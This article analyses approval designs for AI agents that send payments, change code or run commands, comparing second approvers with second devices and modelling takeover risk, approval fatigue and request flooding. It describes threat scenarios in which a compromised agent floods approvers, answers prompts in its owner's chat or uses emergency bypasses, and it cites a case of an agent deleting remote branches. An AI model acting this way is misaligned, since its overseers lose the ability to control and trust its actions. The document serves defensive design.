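A strict recovery rule will sometimes delay legitimate work. If the controller's phone breaks on the last day of the month, an office visit and a 12-hour wait could make the company miss a payment deadline. People who have been locked out once also tend to look for workarounds, such as leaving a spare approval phone unlocked in a drawer. A strict rule that leads to workarounds may protect less than a milder one.

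Enrolling a second device in advance avoids much of this. NIST encourages owners to keep at least two separate means of authentication to reduce the need for recovery. If the controller has a spare security device in the office safe, they can use it to add a replacement for a lost phone without going through recovery. The spare must meet the same standard as the phone, including a trusted display if the design depends on one. Because the spare could also be stolen, somebody should check now and then that it is still in the safe.

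A quorum with a spare operator also helps. Under a two-of-three rule, the finance director and the treasurer can release the payment while the controller waits for a phone. The right to approve belongs to the company, so the company can keep paying suppliers while one employee is locked out.

Blocking a device should be much easier than adding one. NIST requires only one factor to report a lost authenticator, and considers leaving a compromised authenticator active usually more serious than blocking one by mistake. Someone could misuse easy blocking to keep an operator from working, but this is mostly a nuisance if there are spare operators and devices.

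The objection remains strong for sole traders and individuals with an agent wallet, who have no colleague to approve for them and no IT department to visit. They could name a recovery contact. NIST allows the contact an extra 24 hours to pass on a code, but at AAL2 that code isn't enough alone. The owner can combine it with a printed code kept in a locked drawer, which no agent can read unless someone photographs it. These owners have to accept some risk of being locked out in order to keep the agent out, and they may reasonably choose a lower spending limit over a stricter recovery procedure. A company with several employees has little excuse for weak recovery on accounts that approve large payments.

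### Administrators who can change the rule

An administrator who can edit the operator list can get around the approval requirement without anybody's phone. They can add a new operator, lower the quorum from two to one, raise the amount above which approval is necessary, or switch the rule off. Barrett and colleagues expect the policy that sets who may do what to become one of a company's most security-sensitive pieces of configuration.

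The remedy is to require approval for any change to the rule, from at least as many people as the payments it governs require. Barrett and colleagues also suggest separating the system that signs configuration files from the system that delivers them. If approvals worked this way, the payment system would accept a new operator list only with signatures from people who don't administer the approval service. Someone who took over that service could still delay a new list but couldn't get their own accepted.

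A further protection is to have one administrator run the identity provider, where employees get their logins, and another run the approval service. Neither should be able to reset the other's password. Otherwise, an attacker who compromised one administrator's account could use it to take over the other's. A small company without two suitable people could ask an outside accountant or IT firm to hold one of the roles, but this costs money and adds another organisation whose accounts someone might compromise.

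Companies need a way around the approval rule in emergencies, because the approval service itself may fail. Barrett and colleagues call this a "breakglass" mechanism, after fire alarms behind glass. They advise companies to generally restrict it to the team responsible for keeping services running, to monitor every use closely and to test it regularly. Where access normally doesn't depend on a user's location, they would allow the emergency route only from particular rooms with extra physical security. If a breakglass option works from an administrator's everyday login, an agent with access to that login can also use it to bypass the approval rule.

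### What each stolen account leaves standing

The table shows whether the attacker still needs someone else to approve the payment. It assumes that the payment needs every approval the design names and that the requester is not an operator. It also assumes that an attacker who takes over an account gets its login and open sessions, but not the owner's phone.

| Account taken | Two operators on one channel | One operator on a second channel | Two operators, each on a separate channel |
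|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Yes, both operators', if the account can't approve payments or alter the shared display | Yes, the operator's, if the phone shows the real action | Yes, both operators', if both phones show the real action |
| One operator | Yes, the other operator's, if the stolen login can't alter the shared display or reach the other account | Yes, the same operator's, if the login can't enrol a phone or copy its key | Yes, both operators', if the login can't enrol a phone or copy its key; otherwise only the other operator's |
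| Identity administrator | No, if operators approve with ordinary company logins, because the administrator can reset both | Yes, only if someone else controls the enrolment of phones | Yes, both operators', if someone else controls enrolment; one operator's, if each channel has its own administrator |
| Approval-service administrator | Yes, only if another person must approve changes to the rule and the administrator can't alter the display or record false answers | Yes, only if the payment system checks the phone's signature itself, under rules this administrator can't edit | Yes, both operators', but only if the payment system checks both signatures itself, under rules this administrator can't edit |

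In the top two rows, a second operator or a second channel provides the intended protection as long as the assumptions hold. In the bottom two, the result depends mainly on who controls enrolment and the rule. A company considering a third operator should therefore first find out how many people can edit the list of operators. If one administrator can edit it alone, adding a third operator won't stop someone who takes over that administrator's account.

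Some companies could reasonably want an agent to run the IT help desk, resetting passwords and registering phones. That would make the agent an identity administrator, and an attacker who misled it could affect every operator whose account it manages. The agent should have no authority over the accounts and devices used to approve payments, so a person would handle those few resets.

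## What approvers notice and miss

Suppose nobody has taken over an account, the controller's phone generates its card from the real payment, and the signature covers every field. The card shows 48,000 euros going to the account ending in 7713, but the supplier's account used to end in 2046. The company now depends on the controller noticing the change, and only studies of people can show how often controllers do.

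### Altered account numbers in a text message

The closest experiment, *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008), predates AI agents. It looked at banks that ask customers to confirm each transaction over a second channel. Electronic Payments International's *SMS password secrity* describes the set-up. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology built a simulated online bank, and participants played its customers. To confirm a payment, they copied a code from a text message that also showed the destination account number.

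In some transactions, the researchers simulated an attacker who had changed the account number. The text message showed the altered number, so participants could catch the attack by comparing it with the number they had meant to pay. The attack still succeeded in 21% of transactions when five or more digits were different, and in 61% when only one was.

The second channel worked in this experiment, because the message was accurate and the simulated attacker couldn't change it. But the participants didn't compare the numbers. Copying the code may have made this more likely, since it gave them a task that didn't involve the account number.

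For the invoice, 21% is probably the more relevant figure, because a fraudster's account normally differs from the supplier's in many digits. But the controller's comparison is harder, because the agent entered this payment, whereas the participants knew which account they wanted to pay. The card and the fraudulent email both show 7713, so comparing them won't reveal the fraud. The check works only against a record older than the email, such as the last undisputed payment. The controller may still be more careful than the participants, because checking payments is part of the job and the money is real.

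No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment, and it tested bank customers, not finance staff. It is good evidence that people often miss a changed account even when a second screen shows it accurately, but a company's own error rate may differ from 21%.

### Approval fatigue

Newer figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) says this leads to approval fatigue, where people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of prompts. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

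A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is inattentive, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97 commands in 100 if that many were harmless. Anthropic points out that the same product's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do push back on some requests. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, and few developers have a preference about a command that lists files.

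In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

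Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most of the prompts with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. An independent replication would be valuable, although the design would have to be very badly flawed for the true rate to be reassuring when the measured rate was 13.6%.

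People do much better when they expect threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. The average player missed a third of the threats, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

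The players and the testers saw different commands, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of expectation alone. An accounts department is more like Anthropic's experiment in that nearly all its invoices are genuine, but its controller may approve ten large payments a week rather than dozens of small commands an hour.

### Whether a second channel changes what people notice

The studies differ too much to credit the phone for the gap between the 21% from the simulated bank and the 86% of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command. The bank's customers compared two numbers, while the testers had to recognise a harmful command in the middle of other work. The participants also differed, and the studies are 18 years apart.

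No published study seems to have given people the same agent requests on one channel and on two. Kodathala and colleagues found that phone and on-host displays performed alike with simulated approvers, but they leave the effect on people to a user study they haven't run. Using a phone could make approvers more or less attentive. Picking it up interrupts the controller's routine, which might prompt a second look, but the screen is small and people answer their phones in corridors and on trains. Until someone runs the comparison, the case for a second channel is that the agent can't forge the answer, and a company shouldn't also count on it to make the controller more attentive.

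### Choosing not to be asked

Some users deliberately stop reviewing individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

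*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code starts with manual approval, so part of the increase may come from users who always wanted the agent to be more independent and have now found the setting.

Automatic approval and inattentive approval can let the same command through, but they leave different records. With automatic approval, the log can show truthfully that no person reviewed the command. An inattentive click is recorded as a human decision, and an auditor can't tell it from a careful one. A company that wants to know how much human review it has should log automatic approvals separately from human ones.

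Fatigue can also push people towards automatic approval. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched Claude Code into a mode without permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode without checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run nearly anything. Some of those users presumably meant to give the agent that much freedom, but others may only have wanted the prompts to stop.

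Intervening only when something goes wrong works for programming, where a developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It works poorly for bank transfers, because the controller may not notice the wrong account until the money has left. A company can reasonably let the agent read invoices and draft payments without asking, provided a person approves the payments before they are sent.

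### Whether a second person adds a second judgement

Two people monitoring the same system can both miss the same problem. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone, all monitoring a system with the help of automated devices. Automation bias means relying on such a device instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. It leads to omission errors, where people fail to respond to a problem because the device didn't indicate it, and commission errors, where they follow the device even though other information contradicts it.

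Crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

In the invoice example, the operators make an omission error if the card carries no warning about the new account and neither of them looks up the old one. They make a commission error if the agent recommends the payment and they both approve it, although the contract on file shows a different account. If the training result carries over, a company can teach its operators to overrule the agent, but it needs software to flag changes that nobody thinks to look for.

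The comparison is limited because this was aviation research, and a crew shares one task, whereas operators in a quorum each give a separate answer in their own name. That responsibility might make them more careful, or each might assume someone else has done the checking. Skitka and colleagues' result undermines the assumption that adding a second approver must reduce errors, but it gives no reason to think a second approver is useless.

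The instructions given to a second approver affect whether she checks the payment or only the first approver's answer. If the finance director opens a request marked "approved by the controller", she will probably look for a reason to object, find none on the card, and confirm. She has then checked only the controller's answer. To check the payment independently, she would start without that answer, find the supplier's account in the signed contract or call the supplier on a number already on file, and only then look at the card. Hospitals face the same choice when two nurses check a dose, since the second nurse can calculate it from scratch or just review the first nurse's calculation.

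The quorum calculation for a shared screen assumed that operators judge independently. To allow for one influencing the other, let m be the chance that the controller misses a bad payment, and c the chance that the director misses it too, given that the controller has. The chance that both miss it is

m × c

If the controller and director judge independently and are equally attentive, c equals m. If the director always follows the controller, c is 1 and she adds nothing. The table applies this to the miss rates above, although those rates come from other people doing other tasks.

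| Miss rate taken from | One operator misses | Both miss, judging independently | Both miss, if the director follows the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlZomai and colleagues, five or more digits changed | 21% | 4% | 21% |
| AlZomai and colleagues, one digit changed | 61% | 37% | 61% |
| Anthropic, dangerous command | 86% | 75% | 86% |

An independent second operator helps a lot when each person catches most bad payments. But if each catches only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, two fully independent operators would still let about three-quarters of them through. A company whose operators approve without reading should fix that before it requires more approvals.

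The agent can also make two judgements less independent. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an Anthropic experiment from October 2026 in which 50 experienced analysts evaluated a fictional advisory programme for farms with an agent's help. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. The analysts didn't know that Anthropic had told each agent to argue for a randomly selected option without distorting the data.

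Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's view changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. Even so, 52% of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

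UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the experiment covered a single task and that Anthropic had deliberately set the agents to favour one side. Both options were also defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent hadn't made a mistake, unlike someone who approves a payment to a fraudster. Still, if the controller and the director read the same persuasive explanation from the agent, it may sway both of them, and each may sincerely believe the decision was their own.

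### When the agent keeps asking

A refusal protects the company only if the agent can't keep asking until somebody says yes. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a compromised agent that could make up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. With no limits on requests, it always got at least one approved.

They then limited the agent to one waiting request at a time and six calls a minute. Repeated identical requests counted as one, and three refusals locked the agent out. The attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. The rate was about the same for every design that tied the approval to the exact action, whether the card appeared on a phone or on the agent's host. It was slightly higher for one-time codes.

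These percentages come from a simulation in which the approver was a program with miss rates the researchers had assumed, so they don't show how often a real controller would give in. With 20 trials per setting, the uncertainty is also wide (39% to 78% for the default limits).

A rough calculation explains the pattern. If an approver misses a bad request with probability p, the chance of at least one approval in n attempts is

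1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The researchers assumed several rates for p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, including 20% for a changed email address. At that rate, at least one of 30 attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time, and at least one of three succeeds 49% of the time. A phone makes no difference in this model because it changes neither p nor the number of attempts, n. Requiring a second operator's approval would lower p to 4% if the two operators judged independently, and at least one of three attempts would then succeed about 12% of the time.

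A lockout after one refusal would reduce the single operator's 49% to 20%, but the agent would stop work whenever the controller rejected an honest mistake. Accounts departments often reject payments for routine reasons, such as a missing purchase order, so three refusals is a sensible compromise. The lockout should also alert someone, since three refusals in a row may be the first sign that something has taken over the agent.

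Companies usually have to add their own limits on approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven rows of their audit of agent runtimes, and they found no limit on requests within a run in any of those rows. In five runtimes, a single model turn could leave 20 requests waiting for approval.

### Asking less often

Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but a company has to choose which ones to drop. Kodathala and colleagues modelled sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt makes the approver more likely to approve the next. In the model, 35% of attacks succeeded when the system asked about every action, and 62% succeeded when it asked about none. Asking only about amounts and new payees barely improved on asking about everything, with 31% of attacks succeeding, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from harmful actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The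 ranking of the policies changed when the researchers varied their assumptions about fatigue.

Approval prompts are safest to drop for actions the company can undo. In its automatic mode, Claude Code edits files inside the project without any check, because the developer can review and reverse those edits through version control. Anthropic says this mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. A 48,000-euro payment to a new account calls for the same careful review.

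### Making the approver compare

Number matching, where the user types a number from the login screen into the phone, prevents careless taps because someone who didn't start the login doesn't have the number. An agent's payment is different because the agent, not the controller, starts the request. Typing a number shows that the controller had both screens available, but not that they read the account number. Participants in the simulated bank copied a code from one device to the other, and many still overlooked the account number in the same message.

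A better version would ask the controller to enter the last four digits of the supplier's account from the company's own records, and refuse the payment if they don't match. The card would have to hide those digits until then so that the controller couldn't copy them. Neither Anthropic nor AlZomai and colleagues tested anything like this, so its benefit is inferred. It would also slow down every legitimate payment, which is a reason to use it only for new or changed accounts.

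### Hiding the first answer

If the director is supposed to judge independently, the system shouldn't show her the controller's answer before she gives her own. This is easy to do under a parallel rule. Under an ordered rule, she knows the controller approved the request because it has reached her.

A good argument for Schrock's opposite advice is that the controller may have learned something the director needs. One compromise is to show the director what the controller found but not whether the controller approved. For example, the director could see that the controller rang the supplier on the number in the contract, and what the supplier said.

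The director should record her answer before she sees the controller's, though the evidence for this is indirect. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts who already had a preference often changed it after hearing the agent's argument, so forming an opinion first may not be enough. The experiment didn't test whether a colleague's approval has more or less influence than an agent's argument.

### Showing what changed

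The simulated bank's customers missed a one-digit change almost three times as often as a change of five or more digits. Software can compare the new account with the last one the company paid and make even a one-digit difference obvious. The card could begin with "Account changed: previously 2046, now 7713" and put the amount and reference below, so the controller wouldn't have to remember the old number or look for it.

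Unlike a general warning that the payee is new, this gives the controller the two values to ask the supplier about. If the agent can edit the supplier list, it can also change the old number, so the comparison should use records of completed payments that the agent can't alter.

The omission errors that Skitka and colleagues found suggest that operators who get used to the notice may take its absence to mean that the account is fine. When there is no earlier payment to compare, the card should therefore display "no previous account to compare" instead of leaving the space blank. The notice also has to stay rare. If it appears whenever a supplier changes its postal address or adds a reference number, the controller will learn to skip it and will approve the next changed account number just as quickly.

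## Which design suits which deployment

A company that can make only one improvement to its approvals has to choose between a second operator and a second channel. The better choice depends on how likely an attacker is to control the first channel, and on how likely operators are to approve a harmful request they can see clearly.

### Comparing the two designs

Suppose a harmful request is waiting for approval, such as the payment of 48,000 euros to the fraudster's account. Four probabilities matter:

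- c is the chance that an attacker, or the agent itself, controls the first channel.
- d is the chance that they also control the second channel, given that they control the first.
- m is the chance that one operator approves the request when the screen shows it truthfully.
- r is the chance that a second operator then approves it too.

With two operators on one channel, the payment goes through if the attacker controls the channel. It also goes through if the channel is sound and both operators approve:

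c + (1 − c) × m × r

With one operator on a second channel that has a trusted display, the attacker needs control of both channels, or else needs the operator to approve:

cd + (1 − cd) × m

The table uses 5% for m and a much higher value, 40%, for r because a request that fools one person is likely to fool another. These values, like those for c and d, are invented to show how the comparison works.

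| Design | c = 2%, d = 10% | c = 10%, d = 10% | c = 10%, d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, first channel only | 6.9% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Two operators, first channel only | 4.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| One operator, second channel | 5.2% | 6.0% | 13.6% |
| Two operators, both on the second channel | 2.2% | 3.0% | 10.8% |

The second operator helps more when c is 2%, the two designs are equally good when it is about 3.4%, and the second channel helps more when it is 10%. The last column covers channels that are barely separate, for example because one account serves both. In that case the second channel helps less than the second operator, and even using both measures leaves a failure rate of 10.8%.

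A simpler rule follows if all the probabilities are small. Products such as c × m × r are then tiny and can be dropped, which leaves c + mr for two operators and cd + m for the second channel. The second channel is stronger when

c(1 − d) > m(1 − r)

The left side is the chance of a takeover that the second channel would stop, and the right side is the chance of a mistake that the second operator would catch. With the assumed values, the right side is 3%, so the second channel is the better choice once c exceeds about 3.3%, which is close to the exact answer. The rule becomes less accurate as c grows. With d at 90%, it puts the break-even value of c at 30%, while the full formulas give 24%.

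Few companies could estimate these numbers reliably. It is especially easy to underestimate c, the share of harmful requests that arrive while somebody controls the chat workspace. People who take over a workspace usually want to get a harmful request through it, so c can be higher than the share of days on which somebody controls it. The value of m could also be far above 5%. If m and r were both 21%, the rate at which the simulated bank's customers missed an altered account, the crossing would move up to about 19%.

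The rule is more useful for two extreme cases. If the second operator always copies the first, r is 100% and the right side is zero, so even a small risk of takeover favours the second channel. If the operator is dishonest, m is 100% and a second channel that reaches only that operator gives no protection, so a company worried about its own staff needs a second operator however secure the channel is.

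The formulas also assume binding, meaning that the approved action is the one that runs. They don't cover attackers who control only the second channel.

### Whether anyone answers in time

An approval rule can also fail by blocking legitimate work. Assume that each operator answers before the deadline with probability 80%, independently of the others. Two out of two then answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Under a two-of-three rule, either all three answer or exactly two do:

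0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

| Rule | Enough operators answer in time |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% |
| 2 of 2 | 64% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% |
| 2 of 4 | 97.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% |

Requiring approval from any two of three operators gets an answer more often than relying on a single operator, although the third person gives an attacker another account to try. Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds this rule into its approval service for sensitive operations. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and at least two approvals, and recommends requiring fewer approvals than there are approvers.

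The calculation overstates availability if the operators are all at the same conference. Spare operators also don't help if the shared channel is down. A second channel adds another part that can break. If a payment needs both channels and each works 99% of the time, both work about 98% of the time.

Lists also go out of date. If one of three operators leaves the company, the two-of-three rule becomes two-of-two, and its availability drops from 89.6% to 64% without anyone noticing. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* counts an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response, or when the person's login no longer works. Administrators can find inactive approvers earlier by sending a test request, as described in AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026).

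Every rule needs a default for when nobody responds. In AWS's approval service, requests expire after 24 hours, and both expiry and non-response count as rejection. Time limits vary widely. The Dutch bank bunq gives business customers seven days, according to *How do I enable Four-Eye Approval?* The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, written for agent developers, also waits seven days, but sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24.

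A long time limit for approval suits operators with other work to do, but an operator who answers on the sixth day may approve an invoice that a colleague has already paid by hand. For payments, it is safer to let the request expire and have the agent submit a new one with current details.

Escalation should bring in another operator without lowering the number of approvals required. If a two-person rule drops to one person after a timeout, an attacker can submit the request on a Friday evening and wait.

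### A developer watching a coding agent

One operator on one channel is enough when a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop and watches it work, provided that the agent rarely asks for approval. Nearly every command is harmless, so the main danger is that the developer approves the rare harmful one without reading it. A colleague added as a second operator would soon tire of the same prompts, and using a phone as a second channel would not make the developer read them more carefully.

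Claude Code can be set up this way. According to Anthropic, recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions. "Ask" rules still force a prompt in that mode, and "deny" rules block an action in every mode. A developer could write ask rules for the few commands that affect other people, such as pushing code to a shared repository, and leave the rest to the second model. In scripted runs, where nobody is watching, recent versions deny any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it.

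Version control lets the developer undo most mistakes in local files, but an agent can also do damage elsewhere. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes a case where an agent deleted remote branches, which are copies of the code that a team shares on a server. A sandbox protects against this kind of damage by limiting what a command can reach, but the developer has to configure each new capability and can't isolate work that needs the network.

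Claude Code can also relay its prompts to a phone through a preview feature called Channels, but this isn't a second authenticated channel. According to Anthropic, each prompt stays open on both the terminal and the phone, and the first answer counts. The program that relays the answers runs on the same machine as the agent. Anthropic tells developers to turn on relaying only if that program checks who is replying, because anyone who can reply can approve. The feature is useful when a developer is away from the laptop, but it doesn't protect against an agent that controls the laptop.

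If the laptop holds credentials that can alter production systems or spend money, one option is to add a second channel. It is usually simpler to move those credentials off the laptop and into a deployment system with its own approvals.

### An unattended personal agent that reads the mailbox

A personal agent that sorts its owner's email and runs errands overnight can read anything that arrives in the mailbox, including approval codes and password resets. Nobody is watching if an attacker emails it new instructions, and there is usually no second operator. The owner therefore needs a second channel that does not pass through the mailbox.

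Suppose c is 30% for such an agent and the other assumptions are unchanged. One owner approving on a properly separate phone would let through about 8% of harmful requests. If the second path runs through email, so that d is 90%, the figure rises to about 31%. Having a spouse also approve in the same chat would give much the same result as the email path.

OpenClaw, an agent that its owner can reach through chat apps such as Telegram or Slack, accepts approvals in chat or through its own iPhone and Android apps. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced* explains that a request can by default be approved from the chat where it originated, although Discord and Telegram accept answers only from listed approvers. If the agent can operate the owner's chat account, it could answer for the owner. OpenClaw's own apps are then a better choice because they connect to the Gateway, the server that records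 approvals, without going through a chat. But an agent that can take over the machine running the Gateway may be able to change the Gateway's records. OpenClaw advises treating permission to answer requests as seriously as permission to run commands remotely.

For anything involving money, the owner is better off relying on the bank's own app, because the bank checks the owner's answer on its own systems, which the agent's machine can't alter. The owner could also give the agent a separate, empty mailbox and forward only what it needs, which would keep security codes and password resets out of its reach.

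The main drawback of a second channel for the owner is delay. By default, OpenClaw's requests to run commands expire after 30 minutes and count as denied, so if the agent asks at 2 a.m. while the owner is asleep, the command won't run. The owner can extend the limit or have the agent hold its requests until morning. If the agent only reads newsletters and drafts replies that the owner sends by hand, approval in the chat is good enough.

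### A team changing production systems

The main risk from an agent that proposes changes to a company's live software is a mistake that looks correct, such as a database change that works in testing but deletes customer records in production. A colleague who knows the system has a fair chance of spotting it. Two operators on one channel is therefore a sensible design for ordinary changes, but teams have to check that their tools require two people.

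GitHub's agent, Copilot, submits each code change as a pull request, which others review before it joins the main code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asked Copilot for the change can't count toward the required approvals, so somebody else has to approve it.

However, the second reviewer may no longer be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the required number. With the setting on, a repository that requires two approvals could accept one from a person and one from Copilot, and a repository that requires one could accept Copilot's alone. Administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain files, so a team might allow them for documentation but not for deployment settings.

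GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a separate approval rule for a later step, deployment. A team can name up to six reviewers for a protected system, but only one of them has to approve, so naming six doesn't create a quorum. One setting stops people from approving deployments they started, and another stops administrators from bypassing the rules, which they can do by default. A deployment job also can't read the protected system's secrets until a reviewer approves it.

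For sensitive operations on its cloud, AWS offers the real quorum described earlier. Changes to an active approval team need that team's approval. Until February 2026, an administrator of the login service could still reset an approver's credentials and vote in that person's name. To prevent this, AWS now emails approvers a six-digit code that they must enter with each vote (AWS, 2026). The code helps only if that administrator doesn't control the approvers' email and no agent reads those emails.

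A second-approver rule adds waiting time and some awkwardness. Netresearch notes that when the rule is on for an agent, that agent's built-in test page can't finish a run that needs approval, because the person using the page is always the one who started the run.

A team should add a second channel when an attacker who takes over one workstation could probably take over the rest. For the riskiest changes, it can then use Google's combination, in which the person who starts the change confirms it on a phone and a colleague approves it as usual. The team can identify these changes by classifying access by the damage it could do, as Barrett and colleagues suggest. In their example, the power to bypass normal controls is high-risk even on systems that hold only public data. An agent that can switch off logging would therefore need the stricter approval even if it handles no secrets.

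### Company payments

Payments combine both dangers. A fraudulent invoice can mislead an operator even when it is displayed accurately, and the money attracts people willing to take over accounts. Transfers are also hard to recover. Requiring two operators to each approve on an enrolled phone suits large payments and new payees. In the calculation, this design reduces failures at c = 10% from 11.8% or 6.0% to 3.0%.

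The agent shouldn't be able to send money by itself. The *Business API* from Revolut, a British financial technology company, lets a program with the WRITE permission draft payments but requires the PAY permission to make them. Revolut says a person must send each draft from the Revolut app, and if an approval process applies, a designated approver must then approve it there.

WRITE also lets a program update payee records. An agent that can't send payments could therefore still replace the supplier's account number and draft a payment to the new one. Drafts can be edited through the same interface until someone sends them, so an operator who checks a draft on Monday needs to check it again before sending it on Tuesday.

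Small differences in how a bank counts approvers can undo a two-person rule. Mercury, a US company that offers business banking, lets customers require several approvers for payments above a chosen amount. According to its *Navigating approvals*, if the person who submits a payment is also an approver, Mercury doesn't ask that person to approve it but still counts them toward the required number. That is reasonable when the submitter has read the invoice. But if an agent submits payments through the controller's login, the controller counts as an approver without having seen anything. The agent should have its own login with no approval rights, and the company should turn on Mercury's separation-of-duties setting, which stops people from approving payments they initiated.

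Approval thresholds need a limit on totals, or an agent can avoid approval by making a series of small payments. Mercury offers a daily maximum per user that includes pending payments. bunq compares the total of a batch with the threshold, so fifty small payments in one batch need the same approval as a single payment for the same total.

Two phone approvals for each large payment take perhaps ten minutes of senior staff time, and more if someone rings the supplier. One operator is enough for regular payments to an account the company has paid many times. Wise's *How do Payment Approvals work?* describes a simple version for such cases, where a second team member approves every payment or only those above a set amount. A sole trader has no second operator, so the best substitutes are a phone approval and a call to the supplier about any new account.

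### Many small actions

If an agent issues 5,000 refunds a month, averaging 8 euros each, a person who spends 15 seconds on each one would need about 21 hours a month to review them. If 1% of the refunds were wrong, catching every mistake would save 400 euros a month, but a person who clicks "approve" 5,000 times won't catch them all. A second operator would double the hours, and a second channel would secure approvals that people give without reading the requests.

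Neither design suits individual refunds. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. For routine operations, it allows standing permissions, which should be limited to a specific command, resource or type of input. It advises against permissions that cover all future operations of a given kind, because they would then run without human oversight.

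The refunds come to about 1,333 euros a day, so the company could let the agent refund up to 20 euros per order and 2,000 euros a day, only to the card used for the purchase. Anything outside those limits would go to an operator. The software that applies the limits should follow fixed rules because, as AWS points out, a language model that reads the same customer messages as the agent could be deceived in the same way and label a dangerous request as low-risk.

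Setting the limits is a large decision. A permission to refund 2,000 euros a day for 30 days could cost 60,000 euros, so the company should approve it as carefully as a single payment of that amount. Someone should also check a sample of completed refunds each week. The company accepts some losses under this arrangement, but it knows the maximum in advance.

This reasoning holds only when mistakes are small and separate. A wrong refund costs 8 euros, but an email that reveals one customer's records to another can't be taken back. High-volume actions that can cause harm like this need a narrower permission or a person who approves each one.

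### Incident response

During an outage or an attack, the usual approval channel may be down, or the attacker may be reading it. The most likely failure is that nobody can approve an urgent repair in time. But c is also unusually high, so falling back on the ordinary chat workspace is a poor plan even if it still works.

The company needs a second channel, set up beforehand, that doesn't depend on the systems most likely to fail. A phone app that signs in through the company's login service stops working when that service does. An enrolled phone on the mobile network would still work if the production systems check its signature directly.

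Requiring two approvals also means keeping more operators on call than usual. Suppose that at 3 a.m. each operator has a 50% chance of answering within ten minutes. The chance of getting two approvals in that time is then 25% with two operators on call, 69% with four, and 89% with six. Keeping six people on call is hard for a small company, which may prefer to accept one operator's approval for a short list of emergency repairs and review each repair the next morning.

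Refusal by default also needs exceptions here. If an agent asks to disconnect a server that is leaking customer data and nobody answers, the default lets the leak continue. The company can decide in advance that certain protective steps, such as pausing payments or disconnecting a server, need one approval or none. An agent with that power could cause an outage by mistake, so these steps should be easy to reverse, and restarting should require the normal approvals.

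Some repairs will not be on any list. For these, Barrett and colleagues suggest that a coworker's approval of broad access can serve as a breakglass mechanism, so that no one has unlimited power alone. They also describe doing emergency work through a closely monitored machine that connects only to the relevant servers, where each command may need a coworker's approval. The access should expire automatically, for example at the end of an on-call shift.

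Emergency access tends to become routine because it is convenient. Some Google teams review the past week's uses in their regular meeting, where colleagues can tell whether the access was necessary. According to Barrett and colleagues, if the same task keeps requiring emergency access, the team probably lacks a safer tool for that task and should build one.

A company that could stop work for a day without much harm does not need an emergency approval route, because it can wait for its normal channel to return. It avoids paying for phones, rotas and practice drills, which cost money even in years without an emergency, and attackers have one less way around its approvals.
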